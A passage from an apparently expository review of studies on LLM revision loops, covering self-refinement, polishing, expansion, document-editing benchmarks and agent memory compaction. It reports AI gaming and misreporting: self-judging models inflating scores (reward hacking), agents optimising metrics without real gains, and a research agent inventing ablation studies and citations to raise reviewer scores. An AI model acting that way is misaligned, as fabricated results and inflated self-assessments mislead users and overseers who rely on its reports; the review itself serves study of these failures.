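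In one of the Yoruba sentences, the speaker has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. After two rewrites, the translation still described four rats with diabetes, though "he added" had become "he elaborated". The human rater again gave it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it 0, the score for a translation with no errors.

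The prompt included the Yoruba sentence in every round, so access to the source did not prevent the mistake. In another run, GPT-4 received feedback from a separate program that compared its translation with a correct one. The program marked the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply the right words. After two rewrites, GPT-4's translation included the four-month-old mice and their recovery. GPT-4 could apparently read the sentence well enough once the feedback showed it where the errors were.

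Some of the apparent progress was real. In a task that required including about 30 listed words, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every word rose from about 2 to 20 per cent by the fifth round, although the model's own estimate rose much faster.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied a more subjective task, revising personal essays from college applications. Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. The same model acted as author and judge for five rounds on each of 23 essays. Three people also rated each version on the judge's scale of 1 to 10, and none of them saw two versions from the same chain of revisions.

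GPT-3.5's scores as judge rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ratings. The inflation therefore came from judging inside the loop, not just from using a model as a judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human raters also scored its later essays higher than its earlier ones.

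GPT-3.5's scores and the human ratings both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The scoring guide also rewarded vivid detail and the development of ideas. A model that has only the applicant's essay to work from can describe the existing events more vividly, but any new event or memory would be made up. Pan and colleagues did not count such additions, so their results show a decline in quality but not how often the model fabricated details.

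Later research suggests that models' preference for their own writing is less consistent than these two studies imply. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusts for the mistakes that poor judges make regardless of who wrote the text. After this adjustment, the apparent preference almost vanished on a mathematics test, but seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference on a general-knowledge test. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the preference persists when judges follow detailed criteria and is stronger when they identify a text as their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference in its data, and cites a comparison of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

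Repeated revision can go wrong whenever the score guiding it is flawed, even if the judge doesn't favour its own output. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, covers agents that repeatedly try to improve computer code using outside feedback from running it. The score the agent was optimising improved while performance on the real task did not in 73.8 per cent of the optimisations on one set of tasks and 46.8 per cent on another.

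### Abstracts that stop changing

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against inevitable drift. GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference for ten rounds. In each round, the model received the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract, but not the original. Its instructions were to make the writing clearer and more concise, preserve all claims, methods, results and numbers, add nothing, and leave alone any sentence that could not be improved.

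| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that reached an exact fixed point | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Average time to reach it | 2.6 rounds | 4.7 rounds |
| Abstracts left unchanged by the tenth round | 46 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

At temperature 0, the first round changed about 6 per cent of the text and the last about 0.03 per cent. At the default temperature, edits also shrank quickly but levelled off at around 0.7 per cent. Some abstracts changed again after a round that had left them untouched. Four of these were at temperature 0, where a model that always gave the same output for the same input would have made no further changes. All the abstracts still met the researchers' looser test for settling, which requires two successive rounds with very small changes. Fifteen abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, also settled, after three rounds on average.

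Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, the first revision and the final version of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. It chose the final version as the best every time. Average scores rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5 for clarity and from 3.9 to 5.0 for conciseness. Gemini gave every version full marks for technical fidelity and judged the meaning intact in all ten cases.

This shows that a capable model with careful instructions can revise a text ten times without obvious damage, even when it can't see the original. It is weaker evidence that no claim changed, because the texts were short, their authors had already polished them, a single judge assessed only ten of them, and nobody checked the claims one by one. The judge's average score for scientific style also rose from 4.1 after the first round to 5.0 after the tenth, which is a little puzzling because the abstracts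 barely changed in between.

Other models and instructions produce different results. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was still producing new paraphrases after hundreds of rounds. Mohamed and colleagues had small models rephrase news articles, which were still losing accuracy at the hundredth round. Both groups required the models to rephrase the text, whereas GPT-5.5 was allowed to leave it unchanged. No one has tested how much of the difference comes from that permission and how much from GPT-5.5 being a stronger model.

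Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the same instructions and let each repeatedly rewrite its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, starting from a blank page. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the work finished in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model kept elaborating. The experiment shows how much the tendency to stop varies between models, but the task had no source text, and a model can declare the work finished without having reached a fixed point.

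### Convergence, improvement and faithfulness

Convergence depends on how much the text changes from one version to the next, improvement on how well the revision serves its purpose, and faithfulness on how accurately it reflects the source. A good result on one of these measures therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on either of the others.

GPT-4's translation about the rats eventually stopped changing except in its verbs and adverbs, but it was still wrong. The rewritten reply about table tennis served its purpose better because it was more informative, but adding facts to a summary would make it less faithful if the source didn't contain them. Copying the source word for word would be completely faithful but wouldn't improve the text.

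The measures can also point to different rounds. Most of the editing in the abstracts happened in the first few rounds, so any lost hedge or altered claim most likely dates from then. The stability of later rounds doesn't show whether the early edits introduced such a change.

An overstatement can enter a text that already counts as stable, because Wu and colleagues' looser test allows each round to change almost 2 per cent of the text. In an abstract of 1,300 characters, changing "may improve" to "improves" takes five single-character edits, or about 0.4 per cent of its length.

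## Revision that aims to polish, expand or satisfy a reviewer

GPT-5.5 soon stopped changing research abstracts when its instructions allowed it to leave good sentences alone. But people often ask for a more persuasive version, a longer one, or one that answers a reviewer's objections, and a model that returns the text unchanged has not done what they asked.

Suppose a charity's notes say that attendance at its homework club rose from 20 children to 26 in a year, and someone asks a model to expand a paragraph based on those notes. If the notes also give the children's ages or their reasons for coming, the model can add those. If it can open the attendance register, it can look for more. Otherwise it can only reply that there is nothing to add, or write something the notes don't support, such as a sentence about the children's growing confidence. The unsupported addition looks more helpful.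 Instructions like this should raise the number of unsupported claims added in each round in the earlier calculation of how claims build up.

### Making a text more compelling

Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, gave two OpenAI models cautious paragraphs of research results and the data behind them, and asked for a version that was "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program then compared each rewrite with the original and counted the rewrite as drifting if it added a number that the data didn't support, used more superlatives or promotional words such as "dramatically", or contained fewer hedges.

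All 45 rewrites drifted. The researchers repeated the test with an "evidence-locked" prompt, which told the model to stay within the supplied evidence.

| Model and prompt | Superlatives and similar words added | Hedges removed | Rewrites that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | 54 | 96 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini, evidence-locked | 0 | 29 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 2 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
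| GPT-5.2, evidence-locked | 0 | 11 | 9 of 15 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2, the newer model, added almost no boastful words but removed slightly more hedges per rewrite than GPT-4o-mini. Its overstatements are probably harder to spot, because a reader can notice the word "dramatically" but not a missing "may". The stricter prompt cut lost hedges by 70 to 80 per cent, but most rewrites still lost at least one.

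Jha and colleagues describe this test as preliminary. It used three paragraphs with invented data, and each rewrite was a single pass. Counting words is also a rough measure of a claim's strength. Shortening "may possibly" to "may" removes a hedge without changing the meaning, so fewer than 45 of the rewrites may have overstated a claim.

Polishing did not increase the number of unsupported doubts in experiments by Liao and colleagues, who asked five GPT versions and Claude Opus 5.5 to polish paragraphs from computer science papers. This held even when the prompt mentioned a top-tier conference. But their measure detects added caution, whereas Jha and colleagues looked for lost caution, so the same rewrite could do well on one test and badly on the other. The prompts also differed, as Liao and colleagues forbade new results, numbers and citations, and their polishing requests did not ask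 for a more compelling text.

### Expanding and completing essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models revise the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

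According to embedding measurements, the students' revisions changed the essays slightly and in many directions. The models' revisions changed them more, and mostly in the same direction. The shift was largest when the models were asked to complete or expand an essay, but still considerable when they were asked only to correct the grammar or make minimal edits. Even with minimal edits, the models' versions contained 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives than the drafts.

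One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that tensions would last until production costs fell. The point about costs may have come from elsewhere in the essay or from the expert's comments. Those comments could concern content as well as grammar, so the model had somewhat conflicting instructions.

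Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count. Embeddings reflect style as well as content, and the models made the essays more formal, so a large shift in them does not necessarily mean new claims. The comparison with the students is still informative because the models changed the essays far more than the students did after the same comments, although some students may have ignored part of the advice.

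*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) measures more directly what happens as a text gets longer. It covers 1,500 image captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model. In the first claim of a caption, 4 per cent of the objects mentioned were not in the picture. The figure rose to 7 per cent in the second claim, 10 per cent in the third and 18 per cent from the fourth onward.

The paper cites earlier research suggesting that such models rely more on their own text and less on the picture as they write. Another likely reason is that they name the obvious objects first and then have to describe ones that are harder to make out. LLaVA-1.5 wrote each caption in a single pass, without revising it, but a request to expand a short caption asks for the kind of later claim that was most often wrong.

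### Requests that the material cannot meet

Jha and colleagues also tested what models do when the papers they are given don't cover a requested topic. They supplied four real papers and asked for a review of earlier research on six topics, with at least one citation for each topic. None of the papers covered the last two topics. The ordinary prompt allowed the models to cite any other research they knew.

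GPT-4o-mini wrote confident text without citations on all 60 uncovered topics it was given across repeated runs. GPT-5.2 supplied 135 citations, of which 34 were fabricated. Seven had identifiers that did not exist, and 27 had identifiers that belonged to papers with other authors or dates. Neither model's output ever acknowledged that a source was missing. In this test, the stronger model more closely followed the instruction to cite and produced more false citations as a result.

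The evidence-locked prompt restricted the models to the supplied papers, banned fabrication and told them to mark any gap with a placeholder. The models marked 88 of the 90 topics the papers did not cover and fabricated no citations. The researchers did not test the ban and the placeholder separately, so it is unclear which produced this result. The placeholder may have mattered a good deal because it gave the models an acceptable way to leave the request unmet.

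A similar test gave the models fictional research data and asked them to report five findings. Two of the findings required a figure that the data did not contain, such as the computing time. GPT-4o-mini made up the missing figure in all 60 cases and GPT-5.2 in 22 of 30. With the evidence-locked prompt, GPT-4o-mini still made up the figure in 16 cases, while GPT-5.2 marked it as missing every time.

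Pressure in a second round can undo this restraint. When the researchers told the models that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations, GPT-4o-mini filled 26 of 36 gaps. It used four fabricated citations, along with real papers that its instructions had ruled out. GPT-5.2 filled 2 of 24 gaps and otherwise asked the user to send suitable papers.

### Reviewers who ask for more experiments

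In automated research systems, the request for more material often comes from another model. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, runs experiments to improve the method and writes a new paper about the results. The system then revises its draft three times, partly in response to reviews by GPT-4o.

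During development, the reviewer sometimes complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which change or remove one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. The writing agent often responded by making up ablation studies, and the review score went up.

Requests from a reviewer can therefore lead to invented experiments. Miyai and colleagues do not report how often this happens or compare it with a loop that has no reviewer. Telling the agent not to invent data or results did not solve the problem. Giving it well-organised summaries of the real experiments helped more, as one would expect if models invent things when they lack material.

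Even so, when the developers checked three finished papers against the code and results, they found that at least two described experiments that had never taken place. These invented experiments were in supplementary analyses, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. They could have entered during revision or in the first draft.

While revising, the writing agent also added references to papers that did not exist. The developers then made it fetch references from a database, and none of the three finished papers cited a non-existent work. The database can confirm that a paper exists, but it can't verify an ablation study, which someone has to check against the experiment files.

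A reviewer that reads only the manuscript cannot tell a real ablation study from an invented one, so it may reward both. The developers generated several papers from each starting point and chose one from each set by hand. In one set, some of the rejected papers had higher review scores than the chosen one but contained more false numbers and claims.

Scores can also rise when only the wording changes. In *XtraGPT* (2025), a model trained to revise academic writing rewrote 54 papers, and an AI reviewer then gave them better scores.

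Revising to satisfy a reviewer can make a text more cautious as well as more exaggerated. Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. AI reviewers scored these rewrites 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than versions the model had only polished. Some of the changes were real corrections, but others added unsupported qualifications. Two PhD students checked 60 such qualifications from GPT-6 Astra and two other models, and agreed that 36 were redundant and 3 were wrong.

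Liao and colleagues then had another model delete the added qualifications from four models' rewrites. The scores fell by 0.8 points on average, though some of this drop may be because the deletions also removed other content. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's more cautious rewrites harder to read than its polished versions. A loop that keeps whichever version this kind of reviewer rates higher would therefore tend to add caveats, many of them useless to a careful reader.

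### When revision can produce new evidence

An agent that can run experiments can honestly meet a request for more evidence. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent 30 papers reviewed at a machine learning conference, 25 of which had been rejected. In each of five rounds, the agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the paper. An AI reviewer that saw only the latest manuscript then wrote a new review. If the agent could meet an objection only by replacing the paper's central idea, it had to record the objection as unresolved.

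The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research had been carried out or presented, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. New experiments would explain this difference, because they can fill gaps in the evidence but can't make an old idea new. But invented experiments would produce the same pattern. The reviewer had instructions not to audit the code, and the separate AI reviewer that gave a second set of scores also judged the manuscripts. These scores therefore can't show whether the agent fabricated experiments, although it had less reason to do so than the agent in Jr. AI Scientist.

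One of the revised papers shows how new evidence can correct an overstatement. It concerns a hidden trigger that makes an image model produce bad results. According to the AI reviewer's summary, the original measure showed a 76 per cent loss of image quality. The revised paper includes a comparison showing that 30 percentage points of this loss occurred because the trigger covered part of the picture. If the agent really ran that comparison, the revised claim is weaker but better supported.

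Vats and colleagues report an average score gain of 1.16 points, but this figure is inflated because it compares each original with the best of its five revisions. For the ten randomly chosen papers whose scores they list in full, the best version averaged 1.3 points above the original, while the last version averaged only 0.5 points above it.

*Science or Slop?* (2026) describes a revision loop that checks for fabrication. For up to three rounds, one model revises a research paper and another compares each changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the experiment outputs and the code. The loop keeps a change only if these sources support it. The revising model may also skip a suggested change that the paper doesn't need.

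### Revising research reports

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. They can look for new evidence while revising, so they do not have to invent anything when asked for more content. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of these agents on questions that came with a list of points a good report should cover. They asked the agents to add a missing point, change the format, or simply reflect on the report and revise it.

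The agents usually carried out more than 90 per cent of the specific requests. But in revising, they also removed or weakened an average of 16 to 28 per cent of the points covered in the first version, depending on the agent. Even when responding to requests about format, which should not have affected the content, they damaged 21 per cent of these points on average.

When asked to reflect and revise, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research also returned a report without any citations 68 per cent of the time. The claims in those reports may have been as accurate as before, but readers could no longer use citations to check them.

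The average counts per report show that agents both lost supported claims and added unsupported ones. The last column, calculated from the other two, includes claims without a citation and claims that the cited page does not support.

| Agent and version | All claims | Supported by a cited page | Not supported by a cited page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, first report | 64.0 | 20.6 | 43.4 |
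| OpenAI Deep Research, after a request to add a point | 55.5 | 11.4 | 44.1 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research, first report | 62.0 | 27.3 | 34.7 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research, after reflecting | 72.6 | 29.0 | 43.6 |

OpenAI's agent lost nearly half of its supported claims, while the number of unsupported ones hardly changed. LangChain's agent lengthened its report without being asked, and about nine of the eleven extra claims lacked support. Some of these may have come from pages the agent had read but didn't cite, so they were not necessarily fabricated. Across the agents and requests, losing claims was more common than this kind of growth.

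Chen and colleagues also tried turning each request into a detailed editing plan and, separately, passing the revision to another model. When OpenAI's agent had to add a point, these changes reduced the damage to existing points from 30 per cent to 16 and 11 per cent respectively. However, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell further than it had without these changes.

### One rewrite compared with several

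The tests of compelling rewrites and expanded essays each measured a single pass, so they show that one request can make a text less faithful, but not whether a tenth would reduce faithfulness as much as the first. The Jr. AI Scientist revised its papers repeatedly, but its developers did not count the fabrications in each round. Few studies have counted unsupported claims after every round of elaboration.

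Liao and colleagues come closest. They put paragraphs through their review-and-revision cycle three times. In a comparison chain, the models only polished the paragraph each time. The table gives the number of unsupported qualifications per 100 words, always judged against the authors' original paragraph.

| Model and task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, review and revise | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
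| GPT-5.6 Sol, review and revise | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.44 |
| GPT-5.5, review and revise | 0.95 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, review and revise | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, polish only | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, polish only | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, polish only | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Most of the increase in the rate of unsupported qualifications came in the first round of reviewing, and the rate changed little after that. But the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length, so for all four models they contained more unsupported qualifications after the third round than after the first.

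The models also withdrew some of the authors' claims. For GPT-6 Astra, the share counted as withdrawn fell from 25 per cent after the first round to 17 per cent after the third. For Claude Opus 5.5, it rose from 1 to 5 per cent.

Some increase in qualifications was inevitable, because the models had to answer their own criticisms. The polishing chains are therefore more informative. In those, three of the same models rewrote the same paragraphs three times and added almost no unsupported qualifications. Repetition alone did not cause this kind of drift, at least over three rounds. The study did not count invented facts, so it cannot show whether those accumulated.

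Chen and colleagues had agents revise research reports three times, each time asking them to add another missing point. The share of supported claims fell over the rounds for every agent that cites sources. Earlier additions also disappeared. Sonar's reports contained 90 per cent of the points requested so far after the first revision but only 66 per cent after the third, although the earlier requests were still in the prompt. Repeatedly asking agents to reflect also lowered the share of supported claims. The detailed claim counts cover only the first revision, so they don't show how much of the later decline came from new unsupported claims.

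*HalluHard* reports that hallucinations became more frequent over successive turns of a conversation in tasks that required citations, but less frequent in coding, where the task often narrowed as the conversation went on. The paper studied conversations rather than revisions of one text, but a similar difference could arise in revision loops, since correcting an existing passage narrows the task, while adding another example or more detail requires new material.

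## Long workflows: repeated edits to documents and agent memory

Laban and colleagues built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark to test how well models preserve documents when a user assigns one editing task after another without checking the results. The edits, such as splitting an account book into separate files and merging them again, require no new facts, so the model has no missing information to supply and no reader to persuade.

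### Edits that should cancel out

Checking a long series of edits normally requires a correct version of the document at every stage. The researchers avoided this by pairing each instruction with its inverse. A model that carries out both perfectly ends up with the original document, so any difference in content is an error.

In the accounting example, the model splits and merges the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and converts its amounts to euros and back. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, the model has to record that information in a separate file so it can undo the edit later.

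Ten pairs in a row make a workflow of 20 interactions. Every interaction is a new session in which the model sees the current files, one instruction and some irrelevant documents, such as the organisation's expense policy. After the first edit it never sees the original ledger again. After each pair of edits, a program written for that type of document compares the result with the original:

score after k interactions = similarity between the original and the document after k interactions

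Scores are out of 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and the tips for 20 per cent, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the text is wrong.

### Large losses in a few rounds

The benchmark has 310 test cases from 52 fields, including Python code, recipes and music notation. The researchers ran 19 models on it. The table gives the average scores of the best three and of three others.

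| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after twenty, so a short test would have missed the difference.

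Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python files almost perfectly, at scores of 98 or higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Laban and colleagues point out that models tend to be strongest where a program can check their answers automatically during training, as it can with code. In a separate analysis, GPT 5.2 did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. It also did worse at splitting and merging than at small local changes, though the differences were slight.

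Damage continued to build up in longer workflows. GPT 5.4's score fell from about 73 after 20 interactions to 59 after 100, and the decline slowed but did not stop, even though the same edits recurred. The variety of the edits mattered more than their number. When a workflow repeated a single pair of edits ten times, GPT 5.4 finished at 87, compared with 67 when the edits varied. Each new kind of edit can introduce new kinds of error, while a model repeating only one kind seems to settle into a nearly stable cycle, much as the paraphrasing chains of Geng and colleagues did.

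Longer documents also fared worse. The researchers cut the same documents from five fields to different lengths, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). After two interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 97 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90 on documents of 10,000 tokens. After twenty, it scored 91 and 60. Leaving irrelevant documents out of the main test also raised GPT 5.4's final score, from 71.5 to 77.8.

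Four OpenAI models did worse when they could run code and read and write files, even though a program can move a line of a ledger without retyping it. They lost another 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 lost another 3. All four wrote out files themselves more often than they edited them with code, and working through tools gave them two to five times as much text to read. Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up and note that a better one might give different results.

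Documents typically went through several pairs of edits with almost no damage and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair, even though average scores fell gradually. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80 per cent of GPT 5.4's total damage and an even larger share of the other models'. By the twentieth interaction, such a drop had occurred in 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's workflows and 55 per cent of GPT 5.4's. A user who finds the first few results perfect therefore has little evidence about the next one.

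### How much of the damage is fabrication

A document can lose points because items are missing or because the remaining items are wrong. For 38 of the 52 fields, the researchers separated the two by counting items, such as the entries in a ledger:

deletion = 1 − share of items still present

alteration = share of items still present − score

Suppose a ledger has 100 entries before the edits and 95 after, and scores 0.80. Deletion then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 loss and alteration for the other 0.15.

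Deletion made up 70 to 73 per cent of the damage done by two weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it made up only 22 to 27 per cent, so most of their damage was alteration. Users are more likely to miss alterations, such as a few wrong amounts in a ledger, than deletions that remove half its entries.

Applied to the overall scores, these shares give roughly 25 points of alteration for GPT 4o and 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6, the newer model, deletes far less and alters slightly less, so the shares don't mean that better models alter more. The comparison is rough, partly because GPT 4o had deleted so much that little was left for it to alter.

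Alteration is also a much broader category than fabrication, so the breakdown gives no rate for fabrication. Laban and colleagues call it corruption and include invented content, arithmetic mistakes, broken formatting, duplicated or reordered entries, and edits the model failed to undo. If the model drops a real payment and invents one, the number of entries stays the same and the formula counts both errors as alteration.

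In another check, GPT 5.4 judged whether models had really attempted the instructions in 12,409 single edits. Among edits from the lowest-scoring pairs, 6 per cent produced content unrelated to the task. In another 8 per cent, the model could no longer carry out the instruction because earlier errors had removed or damaged what it needed. Wholesale invention does happen, but it explains only a small part of even the worst results. This check would not have caught a single invented entry in an otherwise sensible ledger.

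DELEGATE-52's design also excludes the requests most likely to produce fabrication, because every edit needs an exact inverse and a request like "make this recipe more appealing" has none. The benchmark measures damage from edits that don't ask for new content, so its scores can't be combined with the results on persuasive rewriting and expansion to give one overall rate.

In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers set out the limits of their paper after it had attracted some discussion. They report a loss of 19 to 34 per cent for strong models, which matches the range of the five best, and of less than 1 per cent for Python. They describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human oversight that does not measure how well complete products work. They add that such products can reduce the damage with verification,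 specialised tools and human review. This is plausible, but the statement contains no measurements of a product that does so.

The scores are also a poor estimate of today's error rates. GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, scored almost five times as high as a version of GPT 4o released 16 months earlier, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may well preserve documents better still. The pattern of long intact stretches and sudden losses may still hold for newer models, since it appeared in both strong and weak ones.

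### What repeated summaries lose

Compacting an agent's memory is harsher than editing a ledger because compaction has to discard most of the history, and the model must decide what to keep before it knows what it will need.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, measured how repeated compaction affects recall. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document in pieces. The document had twelve facts scattered through it. In one set-up, the model periodically overwrote its notes with a new summary. In the other, the program kept every piece and fetched the relevant one when a question came. The model recalled about 95 per cent of the facts when the original pieces were available, however often compaction took place. It recalled between 33 and 56 per cent when its notes were overwritten, and did worst when it summarised most often.

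A stronger model would probably write better summaries, and twelve facts is a small sample. The recall score also does not distinguish forgotten facts from invented ones. But the advantage of keeping the originals does not depend on how well the model predicts what will matter, because the relevant details can be selected after someone asks a question.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested how a more capable model responds after facts have been lost. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary of about 3,000 characters, then asked it for particular facts. It answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly and said it did not have the information for the other 60 per cent, making nothing up. The 40 per cent is surprisingly high, because at that rate the summary would have preserved 800 of the 2,000 facts in fewer than four characters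 each. The questions may therefore have favoured facts that were easy to keep. The absence of invented answers is still good evidence that losing information need not lead to fabrication, at least when a direct question exposes the gap.

When an agent loses a rule, nothing signals that the rule is missing. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual requirements in a simulated conversation about a software project. One was to retry a failed operation seven times rather than the usual three. After one round of compaction, 91 per cent of the requirements survived. After two rounds 62 per cent survived, and after three 46 per cent. The model carried on confidently and broke the rules it had lost, replacing them with reasonable defaults, just as Bartlett's participants replaced odd details with familiar ones.

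Each round also shortened the history, to a ninth of its original length after the first and a thirty-first after the third. A single summary that short might have lost many of the requirements too. Zahn and Chana have an interest in showing that summaries fail, because they propose a rival method that stores facts outside the prompt.

An agent can lose most of its memory in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept a playbook of useful strategies and rewrote all of it after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications such as email. By the sixtieth step the playbook had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. In the next step the model cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no playbook.

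Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They give only one example, which doesn't show how often it happens. The example resembles the sudden losses in DELEGATE-52. In both, the model had to rewrite the entire text every round, which put all of it at risk each time.

Some agents preserve their memories well under the same demand. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 questions that required searching files, databases and documents. With compaction switched on, the agent rewrote its working memory after every step. On DataClaw, a collection of business questions about messy company data, most models kept 92 to 100 per cent of their computed values through each rewrite. Across all tasks, compaction changed average accuracy by at most about two points in each of the study's three groups of models.

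The form of the memory may explain much of this. It had separate places for the goal, the work already done, the computed values with their evidence, and the open questions. A model filling in a list of values is less likely to leave one out than a model writing a general summary. The provenance records that Cao and Dou added to their relays may have worked for the same reason. The agents could also recompute a lost value from the data.

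Even so, 92 per cent may be too low for a long task. If each rewrite independently lost 8 per cent of the remaining values, only 19 per cent would be left after 20 rewrites. With a loss of 2 per cent, 67 per cent would be left. Real losses are probably not independent, because a value that has survived several rewrites is likely to be one the model treats as important.

Agents sometimes kept a value in memory but continued to recheck it. Without compaction, GPT-5.5 needed five to seven calls to find which of four stock exchanges had the mining companies with the highest average market value. With compaction, it had recorded the same answer by the ninth call but went on checking it for about 300 more actions. On DataClaw, 42 per cent of its runs with compaction reached at least 100 calls, while none did without it. Sourati and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 repeated an action,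 they were usually rechecking a value that was still in memory. This wastes money but does not corrupt the answer.

### What summaries add

The most detailed evidence that compaction can add false claims comes from one failed coding session. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found the session in the records of an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B. The user had complained that text copied from the screen with the mouse came out with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent worked out that an add-on could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to build one. After compaction replaced its history, the agent built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that there was no way to intercept the copying.

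The researchers restarted this session 35 times from the moment before compaction and had the model write a summary each time. In 26 of them, the model stated flatly that intercepting the copy function was impossible, although the agent had already concluded that it was possible. One summary described a mechanism that did not exist in the software, and at least nine were wrong about how the program handled spaces.

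The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the model did not see when it wrote the summary. The model therefore had to infer the outcome of the investigation from the agent's comments and commands. In five cases it wrote that the question was still open, but it usually supplied a conclusion, as Gauld and Stephenson's participants did when they thought the task called for a complete story.

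Once a conclusion is in the summary, the agent may mistake it for something it established itself. In one run, the agent wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to intercept the copying, but it had only read this claim in the summary.

The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction but in only 13 of the 35 with a summary. The false claims still did less harm than one might expect from this difference, since the wording of the summary had no clear connection with the outcome, and several agents reread the code and overturned a strongly negative summary. A hosted model, GPT-6.1 Terra, did worse. It described the investigation as finished in all 20 of its summaries and concluded in 16 that there was no supported way to intercept the copying, and the agent dropped the plan every time.

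Woolford and Suzuki chose this case because it had gone wrong, and they were comparing ordinary summaries with their own compaction method. The high rates therefore apply when the key decision is missing from the summariser's input, which may rarely happen in other sessions.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured a narrower type of addition, unsupported restrictions and permissions, and found much lower rates. Two models wrote summaries for the next instance of an agent, in artificial tasks with a complete record of which actions needed permission. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2 per cent of one model's summaries and 2.4 per cent of the other's, and unsupported permissions in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent respectively. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

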